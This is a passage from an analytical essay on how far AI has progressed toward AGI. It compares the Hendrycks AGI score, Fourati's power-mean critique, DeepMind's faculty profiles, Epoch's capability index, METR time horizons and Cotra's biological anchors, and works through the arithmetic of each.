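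Khoja, speaking for himself and not his co-authors, gave a 50% chance that a company will have released a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. His median is close to the date given by linear extrapolation of the total scores, which crosses 95% in about September 2028, although he based his forecast on reasoning about separate obstacles. The paper itself says only that a score of 100% was unlikely within the following year.

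Nobody can check these forecasts unless someone grades the newer models. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a search for scores of 2026 models found none. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced with talk of an AGI era, apparently has no score on the best-known scale for measuring AGI. Two scores, one for a 2023 model and one for a 2025 model, aren't enough to tell whether progress on this scale is speeding up or slowing down.

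### Workarounds for a missing memory

GPT-5 can seem to remember things, even though it scored zero for long-term storage. Its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is large enough to hold a long document or much of a computer program. If a user puts last week's conversation into that window, the model can answer questions about it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength in one ability (here working memory) makes up for a weakness in another. Using the window this way takes a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention, and they think it fails on work that builds up over days or weeks.

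Their other example is search. Models make up facts, so developers let them look things up in a database or on the web before answering. This helps with facts but doesn't give the model a growing store of its own experience. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as the model works.

People use workarounds too. Someone with a bad memory can run a business by keeping good notes, so a machine with excellent notes may deserve some credit for remembering. I expect this depends on the job. Notes are fine for recalling a client's address but less helpful for a skill that improves with practice, as when a new employee gradually learns which of a customer's complaints are serious.

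Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on memory storage, and that the resulting kind of amnesia would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

Researchers call such an uneven set of scores a jagged profile. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* similarly describes the AI of 2026 as superhuman in some respects and subhuman in others, and says it is clearly not yet at the point where employers would prefer it to a person for almost every job. People who score high on one ability tend to score high on the others, so a person's average is a good guide to each of their abilities. But GPT-5's average of 57% is a very poor guide to each of its abilities, because its ten scores range from zero to full marks.

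### How far strengths can make up for weaknesses

Fourati objects to adding up the ten scores because it assumes what he calls compensability, the idea that a high score in one ability can offset a low score in another. The AGI score limits this by capping each ability at ten points, even for superhuman performance, but full marks in mathematics can still offset a complete failure to form memories.

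Fourati argues that general intelligence requires at least adequate competence in every essential ability. He points out that human abilities depend on each other (poor working memory, for example, limits reasoning) and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point by comparing the mind to an engine, although their formula doesn't reflect that point.

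His alternative uses power means, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. If the ten scores, as fractions of full marks, are s₁ to s₁₀, then:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_{10}^p}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1 this is the ordinary (arithmetic) average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, takes its place. At p = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is very sensitive to the lowest scores. A system that scored 57% in every ability would get 57% for any p, so the gap between the averages measures how uneven a system's scores are.

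Fourati calculated the mean for many values of p between −1 and 1 and averaged the results. He used the first version's scores.

| Type of average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

The 16% in the middle of the GPT-5 column is above zero only because Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of 0.000001. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, and any product that includes a zero is zero, so its geometric mean would otherwise be zero.

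The scores that add up to 57% show how much this matters. The nine abilities other than memory storage multiply to:

$$0.9 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 \approx 0.00726$$

Multiplying the nine scores above zero by the floor of 0.000001 and taking the tenth root gives about 15%. With a floor of 0.01, the result is about 39%. The floor largely determines the geometric mean, though it doesn't change the nine scores above zero. Fourati says his floor keeps the calculation stable and is small enough not to affect the scores. A floor of 0.01 seems at least as easy to defend, because Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points out of ten, and a grader working in tenths can't distinguish an ability of 0.01 from one of 0.000001.

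Averaging over p reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On the same scores, the overall result is about 23% with Fourati's floor and 36% with a floor of 0.01. The range of p matters even more. GPT-5's mean is close to zero for negative p, so including the negative half of the range roughly halves the score. Averaging from 0 to 1 would give about 45%. Fourati considers the harmonic mean too harsh to use alone and the arithmetic mean too lenient. That supports choosing something in between, but it doesn't favor 24% over 45%.

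His coherence-based score also behaves strangely as a measure of distance. He imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage, with its other abilities unchanged. The ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, but the coherence-based score would rise from about 23% to 54%, a bigger jump than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Raising memory storage from 30% to 100% would then add only about seven more points. A little memory may really be worth that much, but linear extrapolation makes no sense on a scale where one modest improvement can more than double the score.

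To support the lower figure, Fourati compares it with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require the solver to discover a rule. GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% and another version of GPT-5 10%, both closer to 24% than to 58%. For GPT-4 he uses a different test, BIG-Bench Extra Hard. GPT-4 scored about 6% on that test and 7% on his measure.

Near matches on two tests are weak evidence, and later models have weakened one of them further by nearly saturating ARC-AGI-2. Fourati's formula would give about 38% to a system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in memory storage. If the later models still can't store lasting memories, their coherence-based scores can't be higher than that, and are no longer close to their ARC-AGI-2 scores. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles never tested long-term memory, so they couldn't have shown that its absence holds back everything else.

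Fourati's basic objection still holds. For a job that needs all ten abilities, the ordinary average makes GPT-5 look much more capable than it is. But his formula makes GPT-5 look much less capable than it is at translating a letter, which needs no lasting memory. How much strong abilities should compensate for weak ones depends on the work, which neither formula takes into account.

### Google DeepMind's profiles without a total

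Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, from 2023, rated systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they handle. It defined the higher levels by comparison with skilled adults. A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert one reaches the 90th percentile and a Virtuoso one the 99th. It left open how to test whether a system has reached a level.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a way to do the testing. It also divides cognition into ten parts, called faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

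The ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues list differ considerably from the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use. Unlike the older list, the newer one treats attention and metacognition as separate faculties, but not mathematics. Burnell and colleagues also want to measure speed, but separately from the faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Dropping speed from Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score would raise GPT-5 from 57% to 60%.

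Burnell and colleagues propose that testers first give a system a wide variety of tasks for each faculty. The questions should be kept private so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to a US high-school diploma) would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers would calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty.

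This scale sets the human level by measuring people, which is an improvement. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier attempts, including the AGI score, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Their comparison group is also a lower standard than the highly proficient, well-educated adult used for the AGI score, so a system could pass the median in all ten faculties and still miss points on that score.

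Burnell and colleagues also treat workarounds differently. They care about what a system can do, not how it does it, and would test the whole system with its built-in tools. A system that remembers last week's meeting by searching its own notes could therefore earn credit for memory, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would suspect a workaround for poor memory. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a history test no longer measures what a system remembers if the system can search the internet. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison group get the same tools.

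The paper profiles three hypothetical systems and reports no results for real ones. One system falls below the human median in some of the ten faculties, another beats the median in all ten, and the third outperforms the whole human sample in all ten. The paper doesn't combine the ten results into a total, so it gives no percentage for how far a system has come toward AGI.

Such a profile could show which faculties are still below the level of a typical adult. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do, but they acknowledge that researchers still need to test this.

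A profile couldn't show how much work remains, because the same gain in percentile can represent different amounts of improvement. Suppose human scores on some faculty follow a bell curve, and a system starts three standard deviations (a common measure of how widely scores spread) below the average. After improving by two standard deviations, it has covered two thirds of the distance to the average person, but its percentile has risen only from about 0 to 16, less than a third of the way to 50. A system that starts even lower could improve for years and still outperform almost nobody. Counting the faculties in which a system beats the median, and calling eight out of ten 80% of AGI, would again give every faculty equal weight.

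### New tests from outside researchers

The first obstacle to drawing a real profile was a shortage of tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests, with $200,000 in prizes for outside researchers who designed new tests. The competition covered learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. These five faculties, half of the framework, had the fewest good tests and could not yet be scored adequately.

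Entries closed on 16 April. zxsimon, a winner of the executive-functions prize, describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* how they entered with a partner and also submitted a second test, on metacognition, which didn't win. The competition produced new tests, but no profile of a real system across all ten faculties seems to have followed.

On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released a different kind of test. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 simple text and image questions that check whether a model handles everyday tasks correctly every time. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Google doesn't present the exam as part of the ten-faculty framework, and its headline scores count correct answers instead of ranking models against people.

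Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four variants, and when the models had to get every variant in a family right, they averaged 85.6%. Much of that drop comes from requiring four correct answers in a row, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right only 89% of the time.

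Mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, caused 73% of the wrong answers. The choice of questions partly explains this, since 58% of them include images. But visual processing was also one of GPT-5's weaker abilities in 2025, at 4 points out of 10. More than a year later, models that can do research-level mathematics were still miscounting objects in pictures.

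## Capability indices and task length: scales without an agreed end point

The best models came close to full marks on Google's new exam when it was released, which leaves little room to record further progress. Most tests of AI reach this point within a few years. Very hard tests can't distinguish between older models, which all score zero. Two research groups have built scales long enough to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI development, combines dozens of tests into a single index. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Both scales provide values for A and B in the fraction covered, but neither has a level marked as human.

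### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI), about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The missing scores are manageable because the tests overlap. GPT-2 would get nothing right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best reasoning models would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a much easier test of common sense. But models of middling ability have taken some of the same tests as each group, which links the two ends of the scale.

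The method gives each model m an ability θ, and each benchmark b a difficulty d and a slope k. An S-shaped curve σ turns these into a predicted score:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(k_b(\theta_m - d_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50%. Suppose a test has difficulty 2 and slope 1.5. A model with ability 2 gets 50%, one with ability 3 gets 82%, and one with ability 4 gets 95%. The second step in ability is as big as the first but adds far fewer points, because fewer questions remain that the model can't already answer. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, scores rise steeply over a narrow range of ability.

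A computer then looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the scores together. Many sets of numbers fit equally well, because the predictions stay the same if every ability and difficulty is raised by 10, or if they are all doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues therefore fix WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. Like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, this choice of scale doesn't affect the fraction covered.

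GPT-4 scored 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The ECI uses the same method with larger numbers. Epoch AI's published scores are 125.8 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

The index has weaknesses as a measure of general ability. It works from average scores on whole benchmarks, so splitting one benchmark in two would double its weight. It also gives each model a single ability score, although models specialise. For example, Claude models did better than the method predicted on a programming test and worse on a test with images. Still, the predictions were fairly accurate for most benchmarks with plenty of data.

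### Where people would be on the index

The AI frontier rose by 41.2 points on Epoch's capability index from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. If human level were 170, that rise would cover 93% of the distance from GPT-4. It would cover 56% if human level were 200, and 24% if it were 300. If human level were 150, GPT-5 reached it in 2025. The way Epoch builds the index gives no reason to prefer any of these values.

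Nobody seems to have published an ECI score for a person. The obvious way to get one is to give people the same tests and put their scores through the same equation. Suppose a group of ordinary adults gets 94% on WinoGrande. From that score alone, the equation would give them an ability of 2.75, just above GPT-5. But most of these adults would score zero on FrontierMath, which would put them far below GPT-5. The method assumes that one number can predict a model's score on every test. This works reasonably well for language models, which developers train in similar ways on similar text, but people's strengths and weaknesses are very different from those of language models.

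Even on WinoGrande alone, the human level would be hard to estimate, because people score near the top of the test, where a small difference in score makes a large difference in ability. If people got 90% right, their ability would be 2.20, and if they got 96% right, it would be 3.18. GPT-5 would be well past the human level in the first case and about two thirds of the way from GPT-4 to it in the second.

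The index is more useful for measuring speed. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. 80,000 Hours says the ECI has advanced two to three times faster since the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, though other ways of analysing the data show a smaller change. In November 2026, METR reported on Anthropic's own version of the index, estimating that scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If that pace lasts, it roughly halves the time needed to reach any given level, but it doesn't establish which level to aim for.

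Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what an ability of 3 means. One of their suggestions is to translate abilities into METR's task lengths, using a formula they fitted to models that have both:

$$\text{time horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,\theta - 4.58}$$

GPT-4's ability of 1.60 translates into a task length of about 4 minutes on METR's scale, and GPT-5's 2.65 into about 3 hours. An end point in hours would therefore also set one on the index. A month of full-time work, for example, corresponds to an ability of about 3.7. Finding an end point for the index this way depends on whether METR's scale has one.

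### How METR measures the length of a task

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to models. They defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate.

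METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this works in practice. The people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. METR asks them to work as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. A model usually gets six attempts at each task. METR then fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

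$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t$$

Doubling the task's length lowers the left side by b. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the length at which log₂ t equals a/b. At 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the horizon is shorter by 1.39/b doublings. If b is 0.6, that is 2.3 doublings, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over 3 hours.

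The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work without supervision. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a 50% horizon may also succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

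METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, in January. On this set, the 50% horizon is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that the tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to 80,000 Hours, it has doubled about every four months since mid-2024. In its January update, METR reported a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but noted that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes.

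### What fraction 16 hours represents

Going from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is a 274-fold increase, or about 8.1 doublings. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to a human workday, workweek, work-month and work-year, which could each serve as an end point. The table adds a 40-year career. It shows how far Claude Mythos Preview has come from GPT-4, first in doublings and then in hours. The last two columns show when the horizon would reach each end point, counting from May 2026.

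| End point | Covered, in doublings | Covered, in hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday (8 hours) | Already past | Already past | – | – |
| Workweek (40 hours) | 86% | 40% | October 2026 | February 2027 |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 71% | 10% | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 54% | 0.8% | September 2028 | May 2030 |
| Career (80,000 hours) | 40% | 0.02% | June 2030 | July 2033 |

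Because 16 hours is a lower bound, the true fractions could be higher and the dates earlier.

Measured in hours, the model has covered very little of the distance to a work-year, but measured in doublings it has covered more than half. A whole career is only about 12 doublings away. If the horizon kept growing by the same number of hours each month as it has on average since GPT-4, it would take another 30 years to reach a work-month and about 390 to reach a work-year.

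Doublings are better for extrapolation, since METR found that an exponential trend fits the history much better than a straight line in hours. METR also considered a curve that levels off at a maximum, but the data show no sign of a slowdown yet, and without one any estimate of the maximum is close to a guess.

A scale that counts doublings also has no natural starting point. GPT-4 is a convenient one only because it is famous. If the scale started at a task that takes a person one second, a horizon of 16 hours would be 82% of the way to a work-month and 69% of the way to a work-year. The projected dates would stay the same, because they depend only on how many doublings remain and how fast they happen.

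### Reasons to stop at a month or a year

METR gives several reasons why a model with an 8-hour horizon, the length of a workday, couldn't do every job. The timed professionals start each task without background, like a new hire or a freelancer, while an employee builds on months of earlier work. The tasks are mostly in software and have clear goals that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards of success.

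Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argues for an end point near a month. It argues that people use the same skills on a project of a few years as on one of a few months, while the skills for a day's or a week's work aren't enough for several months. If so, a model that can handle a few months of work has no new kind of skill to learn for longer projects, so task length stops being a useful measure and a work-year is too strict an end point.

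But the same article doesn't treat a work-month as full human ability, even within AI research. It predicts a substantial gap, perhaps two years at the median, between 80% reliability on month-long test tasks and full automation of research engineering, which is only part of AI research. Task length stops being an informative measure at one month, but that isn't necessarily human level.

Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% also lowers the fraction covered. According to a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five times its 80% horizon, and Claude Opus 4.5's was more than ten times its 80% horizon. If the factor is five for both GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview has covered 59% of the distance to a work-month at 80% reliability, compared with 71% at 50%. If horizons double every four months,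 models would then reach a work-month in April 2028 instead of June 2027.

The case for a work-year as the end point is weaker than the case for a month. A work-year suits people whose work consists of long projects, such as doctoral students. METR counts only work that nobody could easily split into independent pieces, so solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, many people may never do a year-long task. A pharmacist can work for a year without doing any task that lasts longer than a day, and it would be odd to say that pharmacists fall short of human level. They do gain a year's experience of their customers and suppliers, but a long task doesn't directly test that.

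### People on METR's own scale

The LessWrong post tried basing the end point on how well people did on METR's tasks, instead of choosing a calendar unit such as a month. METR recorded how often its professionals succeeded as well as how long they took, and their success rate also fell as tasks got longer. Extending their curve gives them only about a 3% chance of completing a month-long task of the kind METR uses, so it isn't clear why a human-level model should need to succeed half the time.

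According to the post's estimates, GPT-5 already had longer horizons than these people at both 50% and 80% reliability. If C is the 50% horizon of METR's own professionals, AI passed it in August 2025.

The post proposes a different comparison, which is the longest task on which a model is still at least as reliable as the people. With a and b for the model and aₕ and bₕ for the people, their two curves cross at:

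$$\log_2 t = \frac{a - a_h}{b - b_h}$$

GPT-5's success curve crossed the human one at 4.5 hours, meaning that the model did better than people on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones. For Claude Opus 4.5 the crossing came at 444 billion minutes, or about 844,000 years. Its success rate fell with task length at almost the same rate as people's, so calculating the crossing meant dividing by a number close to zero, which gave a huge result. The author doesn't take this number literally, and calculates that the crossing would move to 35.9 minutes if properly motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks.

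METR regards its human success rates as weak evidence because the participants didn't have strong incentives to finish. Some may have given up on tasks they could have done. The time estimates are less affected because METR calculates them from the successful attempts. But a "16-hour task" is then one that took successful people 16 hours, and we can infer little from it about how many others would have failed.

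The time estimates also depend on which people are chosen. 80,000 Hours points out that an employee who already knows the software might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time. If that were true of all the tasks, every horizon would shrink tenfold, while a work-month would still be 167 hours. Claude Mythos Preview would then have covered 55% of the distance from GPT-4 to a work-month, measured in doublings, and the projected date of reaching a work-month would be about 13 months later.

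### Whether every doubling is the same size

For 71% to be a meaningful fraction, a doubling from 5 to 10 minutes should be as big a step as one from 50 to 100 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data from 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty based on which models solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to the time people take to complete the task.

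Task difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

GPT-4 started in the flat part, but this doesn't seem to invalidate the calculation. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into time. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons. METR's curve uses a model's results at every length, so a flat stretch in one place doesn't distort it much. Between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, counting METR's doublings seems to be a reasonable way to measure gains in ability, even if the horizons in minutes are somewhat off.

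The estimate of the remaining distance is weak because the longest tasks in the data take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect difficulty to keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If each doubling past 16 hours were twice as big a step in difficulty as the earlier ones, the fraction of the distance to a work-month already covered would fall from 71% to 54%. If each were half as big, it would rise to 83%. Finding out which is closer would require testing models on month-long tasks.

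Such tasks are expensive. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that take 8 hours or more, and used estimates for the others. As models succeed at more of the tasks in the set, small decisions in the analysis also matter more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% drop is a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at the recent pace, so it would hardly affect the dates in the table.

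The bigger doubt is whether the tasks represent human work in general. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that a computer can score all of METR's tasks automatically, and that reinforcement learning works best on tasks like that. It adds that AI fails at some simple spatial reasoning problems that people solve very quickly, yet can quickly do other problems that would take people extremely long. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A thousandfold difference is about ten doublings, which is more than the total increase from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview.

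Some evidence suggests that task length is growing more slowly in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI released about its internal research tasks. He found that the length of task its models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart would predict. The data come from one company and cover only four months, but the tasks were real work that people wanted done.

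METR published its next round of measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Only a person can grade work like this, and it is unclear how many hours of human time a good idea for a test should count as.

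### Scales of demand

A task can take a long time because it is difficult or because there is a lot of it. METR's scale doesn't fully separate the two, although its rule against divisible tasks helps. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* rates questions on what they demand and treats quantity as a separate demand. For example, a question with ten simple additions requires no more mathematical ability than a question with one, but it gives more chances to make a mistake.

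Of the 18 scales, eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how much work a question takes and how unusual it is. Each scale has written descriptions of its levels, from 0 up to "5 or above", with three example questions per level. For example, the classic puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities. The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, after checking that its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

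They then define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time on questions that are no more demanding in any other respect. For knowledge of the natural sciences, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3. It had answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hard questions to the test would lower that percentage but should leave the 4.3 roughly unchanged. The 4.3 also doesn't depend on how other models did, whereas an ECI score can shift slightly whenever Epoch adds new models or benchmarks, because the method estimates all of them together.

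These advantages help with tracking B over time, but the scales don't supply a C because they have no upper limit. The researchers expect future tests to need questions at level 7 or 8. Llama's 4.3 therefore can't be read as 86% of a maximum, even though the written levels stop at 5. The researchers also don't combine the 18 abilities into a total.

An end point is easier to add to these scales than to the ECI, because their levels describe the questions and don't depend on which models have answered them. Testers could give the same questions to a group of people and find the level at which those people succeed half the time. In natural science, Llama would be ahead of them if they reached level 3 and behind them if they reached level 6. Romero and colleagues took a step in this direction by defining levels according to how many people in the world could answer a question. Someone would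 still have to choose which people to test and check that the levels are evenly spaced.

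## Estimating the remaining distance from compute, missing ideas or elapsed time

METR and Epoch AI can measure how fast AI is improving, but they have no agreed human level to measure toward. Some forecasters therefore estimate the remaining distance without ability tests, using the computing power a human-level system would need, the discoveries researchers still have to make, or how long the field has been trying.

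### Computing power and the brain

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Her end point is economic, since TAI means, roughly, AI that could raise the growth of the world economy from about 3% a year to 30%. She measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP.

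Nobody knew how many FLOP transformative AI would need, so Cotra started from quantities in biology, which she called anchors. The smallest is a human lifetime. By her estimate, a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP a second, and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, for a total of 10^24 FLOP. That was only ten times the compute used to train GPT-3. Cotra thought it was too low, because GPT-3 had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading and babies may be born with knowledge that a machine has to learn. She multiplied the figure by a thousand. She then cut off the low end of her range of estimates, because some company would probably have built such a system already if it cost only a few million dollars. This left a median of about 10^28 FLOP.

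The evolution anchor requires the most compute. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, that the average one had the brain of a tiny worm performing 10^4 FLOP a second, and that these brains ran for 10^16 seconds. The product is 10^41 FLOP.

Between these two she put a neural network that does about ten times as much computation per second as a brain, and she estimated its training cost with this formula:

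$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

F is the computation for one second of the model's experience, and H is the number of seconds of experience in one training example. The last term is the number of examples that a model with P parameters (adjustable numbers) needs, which she estimated from existing models. H was her biggest source of uncertainty. If a model can learn most of what it needs by predicting the next word, H is a few seconds. If it has to practise learning new skills over months and find out how well it did, H could be a year. Her short, medium and long versions use median values for H of 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year, and this difference alone raises the requirement from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

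The last anchor is the human genome, which holds about 750 million bytes. Cotra estimated that training a model with only that many parameters, on examples that each last years, would take 3 × 10^33 floating-point operations.

### Where today's training runs stand

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives growth rates based on Epoch AI's data. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year, and better methods have made each operation about three times as effective every year. Together, these gains have increased effective computation 10.7-fold a year.

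Six years of growth from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP gives about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. Effective compute, the amount a developer using 2020 methods would have needed for the same result, reaches about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP. Cotra's anchors assume 2020 methods, so they should be compared with effective compute. Both figures are extrapolations from a trend, not measurements of particular models.

The table counts the distance from GPT-3 in factors of ten. The last column assumes that effective computation keeps growing 10.7-fold a year.

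| Anchor | Median FLOP | Cotra's weight | Covered, raw computation | Covered, effective computation | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 67% | Already past | – |
| Neural network, short H | 10^31 | 20% | 42% | 77% | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 32% | 59% | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium H | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 29% | 54% | 2031 |
| Neural network, long H | 10^38 | 15% | 22% | 41% | 2035 |
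| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 19% | 34% | 2038 |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that even 10^41 FLOP wouldn't be enough.

Counted in factors of ten, AI in 2026 is therefore about three quarters of the way to the short-horizon anchor and about a third of the way to the medium one. Counted in plain FLOP, it has covered 1.5% of the distance to the short-horizon anchor and less than 0.001% of the distance to the medium one.

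The short-horizon and evolution anchors differ by ten orders of magnitude in computation, but at this pace their dates are only about ten years apart. The later dates are the least reliable, because spending can't keep growing this fast for long and reaching the evolution anchor would take almost a trillion times today's effective computation.

### The parameter that went wrong

Cotra combined her anchors with forecasts of prices, spending and better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

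The median now looks late, and the main reason seems to be Cotra's assumption about algorithms rather than the anchors. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient a year, but they improved by about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to reach the same accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed somewhat slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

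In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published an updated model in which AI speeds up AI research, with a median forecast of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into that model in 2025, it gave 2030. Astral Codex Ten also finds that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would hardly change Cotra's forecast, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out.

So a forecast can move by more than a decade while the end point stays the same. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who finds the anchors arbitrary, but it also means that even a correct fraction calculated from them would have been a poor guide to the date.

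### Whether the brain tells us anything about machines

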